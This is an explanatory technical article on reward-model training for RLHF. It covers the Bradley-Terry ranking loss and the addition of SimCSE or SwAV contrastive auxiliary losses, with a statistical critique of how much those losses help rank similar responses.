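# Contrastive and unsupervised auxiliary losses for reward models, and whether they help tell similar responses apart

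## What a reward model learns, and why similar responses are hard to rank

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, the score, which should be higher for responses that people prefer. Developers of chat assistants use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People pick the better of two responses, the reward model learns to predict their choices, and a language model (the policy) then learns to write responses that score highly. The policy writes far more text during this stage than people could read, so the reward model judges the responses instead, and its errors affect what the policy learns.

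Reward models do worse on close pairs, which are two responses to the same prompt that differ little in wording or quality. Some researchers therefore add a second training objective, called an auxiliary loss, to try to make the network encode similar responses more distinctly. This loss needs no extra preference labels. Several of these losses come from contrastive learning, which trains a network to encode some inputs alike and others differently. Any benefit depends on what ordinary reward-model training already does.

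### The Bradley-Terry model and the ranking loss

Developers usually build a reward model from a language model that has already learned to predict text. The network encodes its input as hidden vectors, one for each word or word fragment. Developers replace the layer that predicts the next word with a reward head, a linear layer that turns the last hidden vector into a score. The score is r = w·h, where h is that vector (the representation) and w holds the head's weights. *The Alignment Ceiling* (Lambert and Calandra, 2023) describes how the head starts untrained, while the network beneath it keeps what it learned from text. For *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Bai, Jones and colleagues at Anthropic built such models in seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, and typically trained them for only one pass over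 the human comparisons.

People supply choices and the network produces scores, so training needs a rule that connects them. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives every item a positive strength and sets the probability that A beats B to A's strength divided by the sum of the two strengths. An item three times as strong as its rival wins three contests in four. Writing each strength as e raised to the score gives

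P(A preferred to B) = e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)) = σ(r_A − r_B)

where σ is the logistic sigmoid, a function that turns any number into a probability. Only the gap between the scores matters: adding the same amount to both changes nothing. Training then looks for the weights that make people's recorded choices as probable as possible. This amounts to minimising, over all labelled pairs,

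ranking loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected)

Suppose the chosen response scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The gap is 0.5, so the model gives the recorded choice a probability of 62%, and the loss is 0.47. If the person had picked the other response, the loss would have been 0.97. Gradient descent pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down. The gradient for each score has the same size, one minus the predicted probability, which is 0.38 here. At a gap of 3, the predicted probability is 95% and the gradient is only 0.05. Pairs that the model ranks wrongly or by a narrow margin therefore have the most influence on training.

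### What a second contrastive loss adds

A contrastive loss takes an input (the anchor), one other input that should resemble it, and a set of inputs that should not. The anchor and its counterpart form a positive pair; the anchor and each of the others form a negative pair. The most common version, InfoNCE, has the general form

L = −log [ exp(s(a,p)/τ) / ( exp(s(a,p)/τ) + Σₖ exp(s(a,nₖ)/τ) ) ]

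Here a is the anchor, p the positive, and n₁ to n_K the K negatives. The function s measures the similarity of two representations, often as the cosine of the angle between them, and the temperature τ sets how sharply the loss concentrates on the most similar negatives. The loss is small when the anchor is much more similar to its positive than to any negative.

With one negative and a temperature of 1, the formula becomes −log σ(s(a,p) − s(a,n)). This is the ranking loss if the prompt is the anchor, the chosen response is the positive, the rejected response is the negative, and the reward score is the similarity. *The Hidden Link Between RLHF and Contrastive Learning* (Lv, Sun and colleagues, 2025) reaches the same identity from information theory. It starts from a lower bound on mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another, and finds that with one positive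 and one negative sample the bound becomes the Bradley-Terry objective. This derivation assumes that chosen and rejected responses come from two models of a particular mathematical form, which the algebra above does not require.

So ordinary reward-model training is already contrastive, and an auxiliary contrastive loss has to earn its place by doing something different. Developers add it with a weight λ:

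total loss = ranking loss + λ × auxiliary loss

The ranking loss depends on the representation only through the score, and so only on its component along the single direction w. InfoNCE on representations compares whole vectors. Its positives and negatives also come from a rule that needs no human judgement. SimCSE, for instance, encodes one text twice with random noise and treats the two encodings as a positive pair. InfoNCE can also use many negatives for each anchor, while the ranking loss has only one.

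Using more negatives might make the training signal more stable. Lv and colleagues argue that estimates based on the ranking loss's bound become unstable when there are few negatives. In their toy test on correlated Gaussian variables, with one negative per example, the bound's gradients varied far more than those of an alternative estimator. The paper uses this result to argue for a different way of training policies. The result is weak evidence for auxiliary losses on reward models, because the test involved no language and did not compare one negative with many.

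The effect of a contrastive loss depends heavily on which inputs serve as negatives. At a temperature of 0.1, the loss pushes away a negative whose similarity to the anchor is 0.8 about 1,100 times (e^7) as hard as one whose similarity is 0.1. Two similar responses are therefore pushed apart strongly if they are in the same batch as negatives of each other. If only one is in the batch, no term in the loss compares them. Even when they are pushed apart, the ranking loss still has to determine which is better, because the auxiliary loss contains no information about that.

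Some contrastive methods do not change how the reward model is trained. In *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback Using Contrastive Rewards*, Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2024) take a finished reward model and change the reinforcement-learning step. They sample several responses to each prompt from the starting policy, score them, and subtract their mean score from the score of each new response. The method cannot change which of two similar responses to a prompt scores higher, because it subtracts the same amount from both. With a baseline of 0.4, for example, scores of 1.2 and 0.7 become 0.8 and 0.3, and the gap stays at 0.5. They report that human annotators preferred the resulting policies to those from standard training by a margin of roughly 20%. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on preference pairs with no separate reward model. Lv and colleagues derive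 its loss from their own formula by replacing the score with the log of the ratio of the policy's probability for a response to a reference model's, which makes it a contrastive method for training policies.

### Why close pairs are hard

Two responses can be similar in two ways, which cause different problems. They can be close in wording, like two versions of a calculation that differ in one digit, or close in quality while sharing almost no phrases.

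When the wording nearly matches, the representations tend to nearly coincide. Since the score is linear in the representation, the gap obeys

r_chosen − r_rejected = w·(h_chosen − h_rejected) ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖h_chosen − h_rejected‖

Two representations of length 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.995 lie 0.1 apart. If the head's weight vector has length 5, the score gap cannot exceed 0.5, so the model cannot assign the right choice a probability above about 62%, even if the head points exactly along the difference. Training on such a pair also changes the model little. The update to the head is proportional to h_chosen − h_rejected, which is small here. In the earlier layers, the gradients from the two scores have opposite signs and nearly cancel if both texts activate the network in almost the same way. The model can still rank the pair correctly, because a gap of 0.01 with the right sign gives the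 same ranking as a gap of 5, but a small disturbance can reverse the smaller gap.

When two responses are close in quality, the labels become unreliable. Bai and colleagues found that Anthropic's researchers agreed with the company's crowd workers on only about 63% of comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The workers had been chosen largely for the sophistication of their conversations with the models, without screening for label quality. The figure rests on about 320 pairs, and the team suspected that the sample was unrepresentative, because its reward models were several points less accurate there than on the full test set. OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports higher agreement: 72.6%, give or take 1.5 points, among the labellers who produced the training data, and 77.3% among a separate group who had produced none of it. Anthropic's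 figure measures agreement between researchers and crowd workers, while OpenAI's measure agreement among hired labellers, so the ten-point difference is weak evidence about whose labels were better. Even researchers agreed with each other only 73% of the time in an earlier summarisation project, from 2020.

Labeller agreement gives a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong, an error that researchers call label noise. Suppose every pair had a truly better response and each labeller independently picked it with probability q. Two labellers would agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², so agreement of 72.6% would put q at about 0.84. About one label in six would then be wrong, and even a flawless reward model would match only 84% of the labels. Lambert and Calandra say the best accuracy reward models usually reach on held-out pairs is 60–75%, and they call for work on the true upper limits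 for different kinds of preference data. Label noise probably explains part of the shortfall, and the wrong labels are presumably concentrated among the close pairs.

Some disagreement between labelers reflects different preferences rather than mistakes. If 60% of people prefer response A to response B, the ranking loss averaged over many labels is lowest when the reward gap is log(0.6/0.4), about 0.41. A larger gap would overstate the preference for A. The model also learns little from such pairs. Moving from a gap of zero to the ideal gap lowers the expected loss by only 0.02, compared with 0.49 for a pair on which 95% of people agree.

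Bai and colleagues saw accuracy fall as responses improved. The same reward model was 74% accurate on comparisons of responses from their initial language model, 70% when a filter kept only that model's highest-scoring samples, and 67% on responses from policies already trained with RLHF. They offer several explanations for such a decline: sophisticated responses may take more skill to judge, the training data held few excellent ones, and two excellent responses will have similar scores. The test does not distinguish between these explanations, and a loss that spreads out representations would be relevant to only some of them. The team also dropped every comparison in which the worker expressed the weakest available preference, so the data excluded the pairs workers found hardest.

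### Four meanings of "better discrimination"

A claim that a reward model is better at telling similar responses apart can mean that it ranks close pairs more accurately, that its score gaps are wider or better calibrated, or that its representations of the responses are further apart. These properties can change independently.

Pairwise accuracy is the share of labelled pairs in which the model scores the preferred response higher. Accuracy on close pairs alone is the most direct measure of whether an auxiliary loss helps tell similar responses apart. An improvement on those pairs can be hard to see in accuracy on a whole test set. If close pairs make up a fifth of the set, a rise from 55% to 60% on them adds only one point to the total. The highest possible accuracy also depends on how much people agree. Where they split 60 to 40, no model can match more than 60% of individual choices on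 average.

It is easier to widen the gaps between a reward model's scores than to make the model rank responses more accurately. If responses A, B and C to one prompt score 1.2, 0.7 and −1.0, doubling every score widens the gap between A and B from 0.5 to 1.0 but leaves the ranking unchanged.

| Pair | Gap | Predicted preference | Gap after doubling | Predicted preference after doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
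| A over B | 0.5 | 62% | 1.0 | 73% |
| B over C | 1.7 | 85% | 3.4 | 97% |
| A over C | 2.2 | 90% | 4.4 | 99% |

Every gap has doubled, but the order is still A, B, C, and pairwise accuracy is the same on any test set. Growth in scores without a matching gain in ranking is called reward inflation, and the ranking loss encourages it. Once a model ranks every training pair as labelled, multiplying the scores by any number above one lowers the loss on every pair. Doubling the gap between A and B lowers their loss from 0.47 to 0.31. Contradictory labels, regularisation and early stopping limit this growth. Wider gaps after adding an auxiliary loss are therefore weak evidence that the model is better at telling similar responses apart, unless its ranking has also improved.

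Inflation can still affect the policy. Reinforcement learning usually subtracts a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and doubling the scores halves the relative weight of that penalty. The effect depends on the set-up. Bai and colleagues set the penalty so low that it typically subtracted less than 0.1 of a point, and Shen and colleagues divide rewards by their running standard deviation, which largely cancels a change of scale.

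A reward model is calibrated if people's preferences match the rates that the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from its score gaps. Among pairs with a gap of 0.5, for example, people should prefer the higher-scoring response about 62% of the time. Bai and colleagues checked this on held-out comparisons and found that models trained only on helpfulness data matched the predicted rates very closely, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. Widening the gaps somewhat improves an under-confident model's calibration without changing its ranking. Doubling a well-calibrated model's scores makes it overconfident. In the table, the predicted preference rate for A and B rises to 73%, though people may still split 62 to 38. Lambert and Calandra treat a calibrated reward function as the goal of reward-model training.

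Researchers can also inspect the representations directly, for instance by projecting them into two dimensions and checking whether chosen and rejected responses form separate clouds. Separate clouds don't guarantee correct rankings. Suppose the head reads only the first coordinate, so that w = (1, 0). The model then ranks a chosen response at (0.2, 1) below a rejected one at (0.3, −1), even though they are about two units apart. If the chosen response is at (0.3, 0) and the rejected one at (0.2, 0), the model ranks them correctly despite a distance of only 0.1. Contrastive auxiliary losses act on distances like these, so a plot with well-separated clouds may show only that the auxiliary objective was met. Whether ranking improves depends on whether the added distance lies along a direction the head can use.

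## Adding SimCSE or SwAV to the ranking loss

Researchers at Fudan University added a contrastive loss to the reward model's ranking loss, using either SimCSE, a method developed for sentences, or SwAV, one developed for images. Their January 2024 technical report described this approach alongside MetaRM, a separate method that uses unlabelled responses. *Improving Discriminative Capability of Reward Models in RLHF Using Contrastive Learning* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2024), published that November, is devoted to the contrastive losses.

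*Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II: Reward Modeling* criticizes the ranking loss on two grounds. The loss relies on human labels, which contain errors, and it may let the model pick out preferred responses by superficial features. The paper also plots an ordinary reward model's representations of chosen and rejected responses, and the two groups largely overlap.

### The training step

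One update of the reward model goes as follows.

1. Run each response in the batch, together with its prompt, through the network twice. Dropout, which sets a random share of the network's internal values to zero, makes the two passes differ slightly.
2. Take the representation from each pass. Call the two vectors the two views of the response.
3. Compute the ranking loss from the scores.
4. Compute the contrastive loss from the views, using SimCSE or SwAV.
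5. Multiply the contrastive loss by a weight β (the previous section's λ), add it to the ranking loss and update the network.

Many reward models use the representation at the end-of-sequence token, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. The network has read the prompt and the full response by that point.

Chen and colleagues apply dropout after the attention outputs, where the network combines information from different words, and in the feed-forward layers, which process each word's vector separately. Dropout leaves the text unchanged, whereas editing a response to make a second version could change its quality, since one altered digit can make a right answer wrong. The noise has to be weak, though. Chen and colleagues use a dropout rate of 0.05, and when they raised it to 0.5 in a test with SwAV, the reward model's accuracy fell to 49%, no better than guessing.

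Dropout also affects the ranking loss. The group computes that loss on both the original samples and their augmented versions, so each labelled pair counts more than once in an update, with different noise. Dropout is a common way to reduce overfitting, so it might improve a reward model even without a contrastive loss. A run with dropout and β set to zero would separate the effect of dropout from that of the contrastive loss, but the group reports no such run.

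All the models start from Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters and are trained for one pass over the preference data at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁶, while the other settings depend on the loss. The dialogue data is Anthropic's public set of about 170,000 comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness, with 10% held back for validation. The summarisation data is a set of Reddit posts, each with two summaries. The "difference" version of SwAV contrasts the differences between two responses' vectors rather than the vectors themselves.

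| Setting | Ranking loss only | SimCSE | SwAV | SwAV, difference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| β | none | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Number of prototypes (cluster centres) | none | none | 50 | 20 |
| Dropout rate | not given | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Batch size | 32 | 16 | 16 | 16 |

The contrastive runs also use half as many labelled pairs per batch as the baseline, with the same learning rate, so they make twice as many updates in one pass through the data. The group does not explain the smaller batch, but it may be because running each response through the model twice roughly doubles the memory needed.

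The 50 prototypes listed for SwAV may be a mistake. Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 74.09% for SwAV on the dialogue data, but in their sensitivity test that was the result with 20 prototypes, and 50 prototypes scored 73.59%. Anyone repeating the experiment should try both settings.

### SimCSE: each response against the others

SimCSE treats the two views of one response as a positive pair and treats every other response in the batch as a negative. The loss for response i is

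ℓᵢ = −log [ exp(cos(hᵢ, hᵢ′)/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(hᵢ, hⱼ′)/τ) ]

where hᵢ and hᵢ′ are its two views and the sum runs over every response in the batch, including i itself. This is the InfoNCE loss from the previous section with a particular choice of positives and negatives.

The ranking loss needs both responses to a prompt, so both are in the batch and each is a negative for the other in the contrastive loss. They will often be the most similar negatives, because their inputs share the same prompt. How strongly the contrastive loss separates them depends on the temperature τ.

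Suppose a batch has two prompts, A and B, with two responses to each. Response A1 has a cosine similarity of 0.98 with its own second view, 0.95 with the other response to prompt A (A2), and 0.20 with each response to prompt B. The fraction in the formula gives each comparison a share, and the shares add up to one.

| Compared with A1 | Cosine | Share at τ = 0.05 | Share at τ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
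| A1, second view | 0.98 | 64.6% | 34.6% |
| A2 | 0.95 | 35.4% | 33.6% |
| B1 | 0.20 | about 0.00001% | 15.9% |
| B2 | 0.20 | about 0.00001% | 15.9% |

Gradient descent lowers the cosine with each negative in proportion to that negative's share divided by τ. At a temperature of 0.05, A2 receives more than 99.99% of the total push on the negatives. At a temperature of 1, it receives 51%, and the two unrelated responses receive the rest. The push on A2 is also about 21 times as strong at the lower temperature, because its share is slightly larger and dividing by 0.05 instead of 1 multiplies the push by 20.

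Temperature matters more in a larger batch. With eight prompts and sixteen responses at the same cosines, A1 would have one close negative and fourteen unrelated ones. A2 would still receive nearly all of the push at a temperature of 0.05, but only 13% of it at a temperature of 1. At a high temperature, SimCSE therefore mostly separates responses to different prompts, which the ranking loss never compares and the reward model has little need to tell apart.

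The low temperature also makes the push fade once the close responses are moderately far apart. If the cosine between A1 and A2 falls from 0.95 to 0.80 and nothing else changes, the push at temperature 0.05 becomes about 13 times weaker. For vectors of length 1, the same fall in cosine doubles the distance between them from 0.32 to 0.63, which also doubles the largest score gap the head could produce.

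Chen and colleagues give no value for τ in their method or training settings. The only temperature they report, 0.8, controls how randomly the policy samples text during reinforcement learning. The group's public code page, *MOSS-RLHF* (Zheng, Dou and colleagues, 2023), has included reward-model training code since January 2024, but its instructions list only a starting model and a preference dataset as inputs, with no contrastive option or temperature. Without τ, readers cannot tell whether the loss in the published SimCSE runs was concentrated on close pairs or spread across unrelated responses.

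The number of negatives is also uncertain because the paper does not specify whether the code computes the contrastive loss separately on each of the group's eight graphics processors or first gathers the vectors from all of them. The difference version has half as many samples as the batch size, according to the paper, which implies that the batch size counts single responses. A batch of sixteen would then put two responses on each processor. If the code computes the loss separately, A2 is the only negative for A1 and receives the whole push at any temperature. If it gathers the vectors first, A1 has fifteen negatives.

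Pulling together the positive pair, two dropout views of the same response, could also make rankings of close pairs steadier. When dropout moves a representation, the score changes by at most the length of w (the head's weight vector) times the distance between the two views. For vectors of length 1 and a w of length 5, views with a cosine of 0.98 can differ in score by up to 1.0, which is more than the gap in many close pairs. Raising the cosine to 0.995 halves that limit. But developers switch dropout off when they use the finished model, so the gain would depend on whether resistance to dropout noise carries over to harmless changes in wording.

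### SwAV: predicting a cluster

SwAV, short for "swapping assignments between views", compares each response with a set of cluster centres and never compares two responses directly. The network learns K extra vectors, c₁ to c_K, called prototypes. For a view h, the predicted share for prototype k is

pₖ = exp(h·cₖ/τ) / Σₘ exp(h·cₘ/τ)

Each view also has a cluster assignment q, another set of K shares adding up to one. The loss makes each view predict the assignment of the other:

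ℓ = −Σₖ q′ₖ log pₖ − Σₖ qₖ log p′ₖ

where the prime marks the second view. Suppose there are two prototypes and the second view's assignment is 0.9 to the first and 0.1 to the second. If the first view predicts 0.7 and 0.3, its half of the loss is 0.44. If it predicts 0.9 and 0.1, its half falls to 0.33, the lowest value possible for that assignment.

Chen and colleagues refer readers to the original image method for how to calculate the assignments, q. That method computes them for a whole batch at once and requires the inputs to be spread evenly over the prototypes. Without this requirement, the network could make prediction trivial by putting every input in one cluster.

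SwAV does much less to separate close pairs than SimCSE at a low temperature. In the batch of four responses, two prototypes can satisfy the even split by topic, with A1 and A2 in one cluster and B1 and B2 in the other. A1 and A2 can then have identical vectors without raising the loss. The same could happen at scale with the published settings. The dialogue training set has roughly 306,000 responses, so an even split over 50 prototypes would put about 6,100 in each cluster. Two versions of a calculation that differ in one digit would very probably share a cluster. Their shares across the prototypes might still differ a little, but the loss does not specifically reward enlarging that difference.

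The small batch is also a problem. Dividing 16 responses evenly over 50 prototypes gives each prototype about a third of a response, so every response has to spread over at least four prototypes. The original method avoids this by storing vectors from earlier batches, and the group does not say whether it did the same. SwAV might still help a reward model by sorting responses into broad kinds, such as refusals and step-by-step answers, but any effect on close pairs would be indirect.

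### Separation that leaves the scores unchanged

Neither loss accounts for responses that are equally good. Two correct answers to the same question, phrased differently, should get roughly the same score, but SimCSE treats them as negatives and pushes them apart just as it would a right answer and a wrong one. If the network could place the four responses in the example anywhere, the SimCSE loss would be lowest when every pair had a cosine similarity of −1/3. The two responses to prompt A would then be as far from each other as from the responses to prompt B, even if they were paraphrases.

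The ranking loss does not reliably undo this. If people are indifferent between two answers, a person who has to choose picks one more or less at random. With a single label, the ranking loss then trains the model to prefer whichever answer won, and the extra distance makes that preference easier to learn.

As the previous section explained, moving a representation at right angles to w doesn't change its score, so training can reduce a contrastive loss without affecting the ranking. For example, suppose the representation is two-dimensional and the head has w = (2, 0), with the chosen response starting at (0.6, 0.3) and the rejected one at (0.5, 0.3). The table compares this starting point with three ways of moving the two responses apart.

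| | Chosen | Rejected | Cosine | Score gap | Ranking loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0.6, 0.3) | (0.5, 0.3) | 0.997 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Apart at right angles to w | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.5, −0.8) | −0.36 | 0.2 | 0.60 |
| Apart along w, right order | (0.9, 0.3) | (0.2, 0.3) | 0.79 | 1.4 | 0.22 |
| Apart along w, wrong order | (0.2, 0.3) | (0.9, 0.3) | 0.79 | −1.4 | 1.62 |

All three moves lower the cosine, which reduces the SimCSE loss. The sideways move lowers it most and changes neither score. The other two result in the same cosine, so the contrastive loss is the same for both, although one ranks the pair correctly and the other ranks it in the wrong order.

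Real representations can move sideways in far more directions. In Llama 2 7B they have 4,096 components, and only movement along the direction of w changes the score. A movement of length 1 in a random direction would typically change the score by about 1/64 of the length of w. The push from a contrastive loss depends on how the two representations already differ, so it isn't random, but nothing in the loss directs it towards w.

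Cosine similarity also doesn't depend on vector length. If two responses have the representations (0.6, 0.3) and (1.2, 0.6), their cosine similarity is exactly 1, but the reward head gives them scores of 1.2 and 2.4. SimCSE would push them apart as if they were identical, even though the reward model already separates them clearly.

The best reply to the right-angle objection is that the head is learning at the same time, so it can learn to use a difference between the responses that the contrastive loss exposes. After the sideways move in the table, training could change w from (2, 0) to (2, 0.5). The scores would then be 1.6 and 0.6, increasing the gap from 0.2 to 1.0.

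This helps on new prompts only if the better response ends up on the same side in most pairs, which SimCSE does not ensure. If the chosen response had moved to (0.6, −0.8) and the rejected one to (0.5, 0.8), the contrastive loss would be the same, but the turned head would score them 0.8 and 1.4 and rank them wrongly. That consistency has to come from the ranking loss or from what the network learned about language before reward-model training. The auxiliary loss is therefore most likely to help when the network already encodes a relevant difference, such as a factual error, in much the same way across many prompts but too faintly for the head to use. When two responses differ mainly in style, the loss will amplify the stylistic difference.

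### Contrasting the difference between two responses

Chen and colleagues also tried a version meant to match the ranking loss more closely. The score gap is w·(h_chosen − h_rejected), so they apply the contrastive loss to the difference vector d = h_chosen − h_rejected rather than to each response. Dropout gives two views of each d. In SimCSE, these form the positive pair, and the difference vectors of other prompts are the negatives. A batch of sixteen responses yields eight difference vectors, so each has seven negatives. The loss now pushes each pair's difference vector away from those of the other pairs, and no longer compares the two responses to a prompt with each other.

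This version uses the label to decide which response is subtracted from the other, so it is not fully unsupervised. A wrong label turns d into −d. The January report puts both chosen minus rejected and rejected minus chosen into the set of vectors. Swapping a pair's labels then only swaps two members of the set, so the contrastive loss stays the same. The November paper uses only chosen minus rejected, so its loss depends on the labels, and wrong labels can distort it.

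Suppose two pairs from different prompts have difference vectors (0.5, 0.1) and (0.5, −0.1), and w = (1, 0). Both score gaps are 0.5, so the reward model ranks both pairs correctly. The cosine between the vectors is 0.92. If each vector has a cosine of 0.98 with its own second view, the contrastive loss at a temperature of 0.05 is about 0.28. If a labeller reverses the second pair by mistake, its vector becomes (−0.5, 0.1). The cosine between the two pairs falls to −0.92 and the contrastive loss drops almost to zero, so the loss is lower with the wrong label than with the right one.

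SimCSE conflicts with the ranking loss because it pushes the difference vectors in different directions, while the reward head ranks every pair correctly only if w·d is positive for all of them. For eight vectors of equal length, the SimCSE loss is lowest when they are spread evenly and add up to zero. Their score gaps then also add up to zero, so the model cannot rank all eight pairs correctly. Including both d and −d in the loss eases the conflict. The loss is then lowest when the eight difference vectors are at right angles to one another, and a weight vector pointing along their sum gives every pair a positive gap.

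How much the one-sign version hurts in practice again depends on the temperature. The vectors can share a moderate component along w and differ in the thousands of other directions. If each vector has half its length along w and the rest in a direction of its own, any two have a cosine of 0.25. At a temperature of 0.05, negatives that far away barely affect the loss. At a temperature of 1, the seven negatives together get 77% of the softmax probability, and the loss keeps pushing to reduce the shared component, which is the one the reward head uses.

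SwAV avoids most of this problem. If all the prototypes have the same component along w, that component adds the same amount to every h·cₖ and cancels out of the shares. The difference vectors can then all point the same way along w and still fall into different clusters based on their other components. For example, one cluster might contain pairs in which people preferred the more cautious answer, and another might contain pairs in which they preferred the more detailed one.

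## What the SimCSE and SwAV comparisons found

Chen and colleagues compared a reward model trained with only the ranking loss against four models that added SimCSE or SwAV, each in an ordinary and a difference version. They measured how accurately each model ranked held-out pairs, trained a policy against each model, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers. Accuracy rose by less than one percentage point on test data like the training data, and by up to 2.6 points on other data. The policies trained against the contrastive models won more comparisons than they lost, but most of the tests were small, and on one benchmark those policies also wrote longer answers.

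### Pairwise accuracy

Two of the test sets, Anthropic's comparisons on helpfulness and harmlessness (HH) and the Reddit summaries, came from the same sources as the training data. The other two, WebGPT and SHP (Stanford Human Preferences), were out-of-distribution data used to check how well models trained on HH generalise. WebGPT contains comparisons between answers from an OpenAI system that could search the web, and SHP contains preferences inferred from votes on Reddit comments.

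| Test set (accuracy in %) | Ranking loss only | SwAV | SwAV, difference version | SimCSE | SimCSE, difference version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH | 73.69 | 74.09 | 73.59 | 74.58 | 73.77 |
| Summaries | 73.22 | 73.75 | 73.13 | 73.48 | 73.40 |
| WebGPT | 60.21 | 62.77 | 62.10 | 60.35 | 62.10 |
| SHP | 52.05 | 53.11 | 53.51 | 53.69 | 54.34 |
| Mean | 64.79 | 65.93 | 65.58 | 65.53 | 65.90 |

On HH, the four contrastive models scored between 0.10 points below the baseline and 0.89 above it, and on the summaries between 0.09 below and 0.53 above. The gains were larger out of distribution, where all four models beat the baseline on both WebGPT and SHP. These gains account for most of the rise in the mean. For SwAV, they make up 3.62 of the 4.55 points gained across the four datasets.

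The eight gains in eight comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because all four contrastive models share one baseline. If that single training run happened to turn out badly, every gain on a given test set is too large by the same amount. The order of the methods also changes between datasets. SimCSE was best on HH but gained only 0.14 points on WebGPT, where SwAV did best, and SimCSE's difference version was best on SHP. All the models did poorly on SHP, where even the best ranked about 46% of pairs wrongly, compared with 50% for guessing.

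### How much of the gain could be chance

When two reward models rank the same test pairs, only the pairs on which they disagree show which is better. Suppose the new model alone is right on b pairs and the baseline alone on c, out of n. The difference in accuracy is (b − c)/n. If neither model is really better, each disagreement is a coin toss, and b − c has a standard deviation of √(b + c). Dividing by n gives the standard error of the difference:

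standard error = √(b + c) / n = √(d / n)

where d is the share of pairs on which the models disagree. A difference of about two standard errors or more is unlikely to come from the choice of test pairs alone.

The group held back a tenth of the HH comparisons for validation, about 17,000 pairs. It does not report d, the share of pairs on which the two models disagree. If the models were each 74% accurate and made independent errors, d would be about 38%. But they started from the same network and learned from the same labels, so d is probably well below that.

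| Share of pairs on which the models disagree | Standard error, 17,000 pairs | Standard error, 2,000 pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.17 points | 0.50 points |
| 10% | 0.24 points | 0.71 points |
| 20% | 0.34 points | 1.00 point |

With 17,000 test pairs and 10% disagreement between the models, SimCSE's gain of 0.89 points is 3.7 standard errors. SimCSE would be right on about 926 of the 1,700 pairs where the models differ, and the baseline on 774. SwAV's gain of 0.40 points is 1.6 standard errors, and the two difference versions, at −0.10 and +0.08, are indistinguishable from the baseline. So on HH, only SimCSE's gain would clearly hold on a different sample of test pairs.

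The last column is included because the group may have used fewer test pairs. The group doesn't report how many pairs its accuracy figures are based on, and some of the figures are identical. On HH, SwAV's difference version and SwAV with 50 and with 2,000 prototypes all score 73.59%. On WebGPT, both difference versions score 62.10%. With 17,000 pairs, each pair is worth 0.006 percentage points, so matches to the second decimal should be rare. They are more likely with one or two thousand pairs. This evidence is circumstantial, but with 2,000 pairs even SimCSE's gain would be between 0.9 and 1.8 standard errors.

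The formula also leaves out the variation between training runs. Someone who trains the same reward model again with a different random seed changes the order of the data, the starting weights of the reward head and the dropout noise, and gets a slightly different accuracy. Chen and colleagues report no repeated seeds. Their sensitivity test for SwAV gives some idea of how large the variation may be. It starts from 20 prototypes, a weight β of 0.1 and a dropout rate of 0.05, and changes one setting at a time:

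| Setting changed | Accuracy on HH (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 74.09 |
| 50 prototypes | 73.59 |
| 100 prototypes | 72.33 |
| 2,000 prototypes | 73.59 |
| 20,000 prototypes | 72.94 |
| β of 0.01 | 74.09 |
| β of 0.5 | 72.43 |
| Dropout rate of 0.1 | 73.34 |
| Dropout rate of 0.3 | 59.86 |
| Dropout rate of 0.5 | 48.94 |

Changing only the number of prototypes moves accuracy by 1.76 points, about twice the largest gain from any method on HH. The group calls this impact minimal and takes it as a sign of stability, but by that standard the gains over the baseline are minimal too. Accuracy falls from 20 prototypes to 100, recovers at 2,000 and falls again at 20,000, which looks more like noise than an effect of the setting. The standard deviation of the five results is 0.68 points. If all of it were noise between runs, the difference between two single runs would have a standard deviation of about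 0.96 points, and noise could easily produce a gain as large as SimCSE's 0.89. Some of the spread may be a real effect of the prototypes, so 0.68 probably overestimates the noise, but the paper has no better figure.

Only two of the ten settings beat the baseline's 73.69%. If SwAV used the 50 prototypes listed in the paper's settings, its accuracy was 0.10 points below the baseline, not 0.40 above it. The paper describes no separate test set for HH. If the researchers chose the setting by its accuracy on the same pairs they used for the reported result, that result is biased upwards, because the best of ten noisy results tends to be partly due to luck.

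Cutting the contrastive loss's weight β from 0.1 to 0.01 left accuracy at exactly 74.09%, and raising it to 0.5 took accuracy 1.26 points below the baseline. If the contrastive loss were producing the gain, a tenfold cut in its weight should probably have reduced the gain. The contrastive runs also used smaller batches than the baseline and extra dropout copies in the ranking loss, and either difference could account for a gain of 0.40 points. The group reports no test of other weights for SimCSE, which had a weight of 1.

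### Comparing the policies

The group then trained policies for 2,000 iterations with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. "Plain PPO" below means the policy trained against the baseline reward model. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with plain PPO's on 100 prompts per task. The helpfulness prompts came from the test data, and the harmlessness prompts were red-teaming prompts, written to provoke harmful answers. Each cell gives wins, ties and losses for the contrastive method.

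| Method | Harmlessness | Helpfulness | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| SwAV | 9 / 86 / 5 | 26 / 57 / 17 | 55 / 11 / 34 |
| SwAV, difference version | 12 / 82 / 6 | 30 / 50 / 20 | 62 / 5 / 33 |
| SimCSE | 66 / 27 / 7 | 35 / 44 / 21 | 50 / 7 / 43 |
| SimCSE, difference version | 23 / 67 / 10 | 29 / 51 / 20 | 46 / 12 / 42 |

All twelve cells have more wins than losses. The coin-toss argument applies here too, with ties dropped: if two policies are equally good, wins minus losses has a standard error of √(wins + losses). On harmlessness, SimCSE's lead of 59 is 6.9 standard errors, and SwAV's lead of 4 is about one. None of the four leads on helpfulness reaches two standard errors. On summaries, the two SwAV versions lead by 2.2 and 3.0 standard errors, and both SimCSE versions lead by less than one. The four methods share one baseline policy, so a poor plain PPO run would improve all four records.

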